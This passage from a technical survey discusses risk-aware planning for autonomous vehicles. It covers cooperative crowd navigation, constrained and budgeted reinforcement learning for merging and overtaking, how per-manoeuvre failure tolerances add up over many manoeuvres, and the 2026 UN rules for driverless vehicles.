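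Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that narrower forecasts are not enough. Even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly would find no way through a group walking toward it shoulder to shoulder, although the people would make room for it. In one cafeteria scene, the robot ran into a wall while trying to get out of the way. The same forecasting problem arises on a motorway if cars drive 20 metres apart and the ego vehicle needs 30 metres to merge. A perfect forecast of how traffic would move without the ego vehicle contains no gap large enough, but a driver may drop back once the ego vehicle starts to move over.

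Trautman's solution is to predict the paths of the people and the robot together, using a joint probability distribution that captures how they make room for each other. The robot takes its own path from this distribution. Trautman compared planners in 488 runs through a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At close to one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so its extra caution did not make it safer in this crowd.

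A planner that relies on other drivers to cooperate is dangerous when they do not. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) includes a test in which the ego vehicle joins a road from a ramp and has to work out whether an approaching driver will yield. Three planners that predicted the driver's reaction to the ego vehicle's plan collided in 15% to 25% of 20 runs, because their predictions were too optimistic. A fourth consistently overestimated the risk and drove too cautiously.

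*When to Probe and When to Act* contains a compromise, in which the required margin shrinks as the ego vehicle learns about the driver. At each step, the plan should satisfy

CVaR_δ(G) ≥ h + κ · Var(θ),

where h is a fixed minimum, Var(θ) is the remaining uncertainty about the driver's disposition and κ is a weight. With h = 1 metre and κ = 2, a variance of 1 requires 3 metres. If a few seconds of watching reduce the variance to 0.25, 1.5 metres will do. The planner may break this constraint at a price, so it never runs out of options. In simulation, it completed 94.6% of lane merges and 93.2% of intersection crossings, and collided in 1.2% and 1.4%. These were the lowest collision rates among the planners compared, but a car that merged ten times a day at 1.2% would crash on about one day in nine.

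### When braking is dangerous too

Braking to avoid one collision can cause another, because the driver behind may not stop in time. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this conflict at a simulated intersection. A cyclist may run a red light in front of the ego vehicle while another car follows 1 metre behind and a third drives alongside.

Lian and colleagues set separate limits on the collisions and near-collisions with each of the three. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method, gives each cost k a penalty λₖ that grows while the policy exceeds the limit. Each training step then changes the policy in the direction

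(change that raises the reward) − Σ wₖ λₖ · (change that raises cost k),

with every wₖ equal to 1. If one cost calls for braking and another for keeping speed, their terms partly cancel, and the policy may stop improving or swing back and forth. Lian and colleagues instead recalculate the weights for every recorded step:

wₖ = σ(3Δₖ + ln λₖ + ρₖ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Δₖ measures how much the action raises cost k, immediately and later on. The fixed priority ρₖ is 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for the car alongside and −2 for the car behind. If λₖ = 1 and Δₖ = 0 for all three, the weights are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.12. An action with Δₖ = 1 for the car behind raises that car's weight to 0.73.

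The method is called Bayesian because ln λₖ + ρₖ acts as a prior belief that constraint k is critical and 3Δₖ acts as new evidence. But the evidence formula is chosen by hand rather than estimated from data, so wₖ is not a measured probability. The weights are used only during training.

The table compares their policy with three others. CRPO sets the reward aside whenever the policy violates a constraint.

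| Policy | All collisions | With the cyclist | With the car behind | With the car alongside | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraints | 44% | 36% | 0% | 8% | 14.2 km/h |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23% | 16% | 6% | 1% | 11.2 km/h |
| PPO-Lagrangian with CRPO | 16.5% | 9% | 1% | 6.5% | 12.8 km/h |
| BAP-SRL | 9% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 13.3 km/h |

The unconstrained policy was never hit from behind. PPO-Lagrangian drove more slowly and hit the cyclist less often, but collided with the car behind in 6% of runs. BAP-SRL was faster and safer overall than PPO-Lagrangian, so PPO-Lagrangian's drawbacks came partly from poor training, not only from its caution. However, BAP-SRL had the roughest ride, with the highest average jerk (4.7 m/s³, against 3.3 for PPO-Lagrangian).

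The fixed priorities account for much of the improvement. With equal priorities for all three road users, the collision rate was 18% overall and 9% for the cyclist. A person, not the learner, therefore has to decide whose safety counts for more.

With 100 test runs, the true collision rate of BAP-SRL could be anywhere between about 4% and 16%, and the difference between 3% and 6% for the car behind could be due to chance. The scene is also designed to be hostile, and the policy is given the true positions of everyone in it.

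### One policy for many risk budgets

Leurent argues that absolute safety is impossible, or possible only by sacrificing usability, because any interaction could end in an accident if the other driver behaved badly enough. The designer must therefore choose how much risk to accept. With a fixed penalty or budget, changing the accepted level of risk requires retraining. For example, to plot collision rate against crossing time, Bouton and colleagues trained a separate policy for each reward setting.

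Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, train one policy for the whole range of budgets. The policy takes the traffic state s and a budget β for the expected cost from that point on. It outputs an action a and a new budget β′ to use at the next step.

The method learns two value functions:

Q_r(s, a, β′) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] and Q_c(s, a, β′) = E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ]

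The first is the expected total reward and the second the expected total cost if the car takes action a in state s, passes on the budget β′ and then follows the policy. At each step, the policy chooses probabilities for the pairs (a, β′) that

maximise E[ Q_r(s, a, β′) ] subject to E[ Q_c(s, a, β′) ] ≤ β.

If several choices are equally rewarding, it takes the one with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose the ego vehicle is behind a slow truck and has three options. Staying there has a cost of 0 and a reward of 5, overtaking quickly has a cost of 0.2 and a reward of 8, and a longer overtaking manoeuvre has a cost of 0.6 and a reward of 10. With β = 0.1, the best policy is to stay half the time and overtake quickly half the time, for an average reward of 6.5. With β = 0.3, the best policy is to choose the quick manoeuvre 75% of the time and the long one 25%, for an average reward of 8.5. Carrara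 and colleagues show that the policy never needs to mix more than two options. Their algorithm finds these by plotting each option's reward against its cost and following the upper edge of the shape that encloses the points.

The next budget matches the option the car picks. In the first case, a budget of 0.1 becomes 0.2 if the car overtakes and 0 if it stays behind.

The training data must cover cautious driving as well as fast driving. Carrara and colleagues therefore start each training drive with a random budget and keep exploration within that budget on average. They tested this in a maze with a safe corridor and a risky but more rewarding one. With ordinary exploration, the agent ignored the safe corridor, and the resulting policy did badly at low budgets.

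Training may also fail to converge. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a table of values, each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so repeated updates lead to a single answer. Carrara and colleagues prove that the budgeted update lacks this property. A tiny change in an option's estimated cost can push it over the budget and greatly change the achievable reward. Their estimates converged in the experiments, but Leurent considers convergence a concern in general.

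### Results on a two-way road

In the driving test, the ego vehicle follows slow cars on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. Its reward is proportional to its speed. Each second in the oncoming lane adds 1/15 to the cost, and a run lasts 15 seconds, so the total cost is the share of the run spent in that lane.

For comparison, Carrara and colleagues trained ten policies to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, each with a different fixed penalty λ. The single budgeted policy did almost as well as these ten, controlled the expected cost better, and gave results that varied less between training runs. With a budget of β = 1, the car moved into the oncoming lane at once and drove as fast as it could, dodging oncoming cars. With β = 0.2, it sometimes overtook and quickly returned to its lane. With β = 0, it drove slowly and generally stayed in its lane.

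But at β = 0 the measured cost was about 0.1 instead of zero. Carrara and colleagues suggest that the network underestimated the cost, partly because it learned from samples instead of exact averages. The scale of β is also misleading, because training discounts later costs with γ = 0.9. With one decision per second, a car that spent all 15 seconds in the oncoming lane would have a discounted cost of only 0.53, so any budget above that places no limit on time in that lane.

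Even a policy that met its budget exactly would limit only the expected cost. Ignoring discounting, a car with β = 0.1 could spend a tenth of every drive in the oncoming lane, or all of one drive in ten. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the cost reaches c is at most β/c, so the car would spend half a drive or more on the wrong side in at most 20% of drives. These limits do not bound the probability of harm, because one second in front of a truck may be fatal, while a long stretch in an empty oncoming lane may be harmless.

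The designer could instead set the cost to 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, which would make β a limit on the collision probability. But an error of 0.1 in the estimated cost, as in the driving test, would then be a hundred times larger than a budget of 0.001. The rarity of accidents would also become a problem again. The learned policies in Leurent's thesis needed about 15 hours of simulated driving, which included some 2,000 collisions. That many collisions would be enough to estimate the expected cost, but a careful learner would have almost none to learn from.

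### How a small tolerance adds up

A tolerance of δ = 0.001 sounds strict for one manoeuvre. Over 100 independent manoeuvres, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%,

so a car that makes 100 manoeuvres a day should fail at least once on about 10% of days. The table also gives the average distance between failures for a car that drives 50 km a day.

| Tolerance δ per manoeuvre | Days with at least one failure | Distance between failures |
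|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 50 km |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 500 km |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 5,000 km |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 500,000 km |

If every failure were a crash, matching the US average of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km would require a δ of about 0.0000006. Matching the highest estimate for San Francisco, one crash per 24,800 km, would allow a δ of 0.00002.

A gap that is slightly too short counts as a failure, so most failures are not crashes. At δ = 0.001, the ego vehicle would match the US figure if no more than one failure in 1,600 led to a police-reported crash. Designers therefore need to know how serious failures are as well as how often they occur.

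A car with a wrong driver model may repeat the same mistake at the same junction, so real manoeuvres are not independent and failures bunch together on fewer days. The average stays at one failure every ten days, and the probability of a failure on a given day can't exceed 100 · 0.001 = 10%, however the manoeuvres are related. Bunching can be worse in a fleet, because a fault in the shared software could cause many failures in the same situation. A thousand cars with this tolerance would average about 100 failures a day.

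A designer can also start from a daily limit on risk and divide it among the manoeuvres. Split equally over 100 manoeuvres, a limit of 0.1% a day allows 0.001% for each. Unequal shares may save time. If a looser tolerance saves 20 seconds at a busy left turn but 1 second on an empty road, most of the risk should go to the left turn. The budgeted policy makes a similar division when it chooses how much budget to pass on, although its budget limits expected cost rather than probability.

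### Risk targets in the 2026 regulations

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations (WP.29) approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The two texts are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones. Countries still have to put the rules into effect. Canada, for example, needs domestic regulation first.

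Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes the draft's central principle, that a system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This principle does not specify a value for δ. According to the report of WP.29's March 2026 session, published by GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules depend less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the system is safe (the safety case), and monitoring on the road.

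A competent and careful driver is a stricter standard than the average crash rate, which includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers, but it is harder to quantify. Waymo's comparison of its Santa Monica crash with a model of an attentive driver shows one way to apply the standard to a single event, but the comparison covers only the response after the child came into view.

Bennett Jones adds that a system may not rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. This would rule out a policy that keeps training while it drives. A planner that only updates its estimate of another driver's θ leaves its program unchanged, and regulators may have to decide whether the ban covers it.

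Monitoring cars on the road can supply evidence that a test programme cannot. A fleet would have to drive 2.4 million km without a police-reported crash to show that it is at least as safe as the US average. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50 km a day, would cover that distance in 48 days. To show the same for deaths, with a human rate of one per 30 million miles, the fleet would have to drive for nearly eight years without a death.
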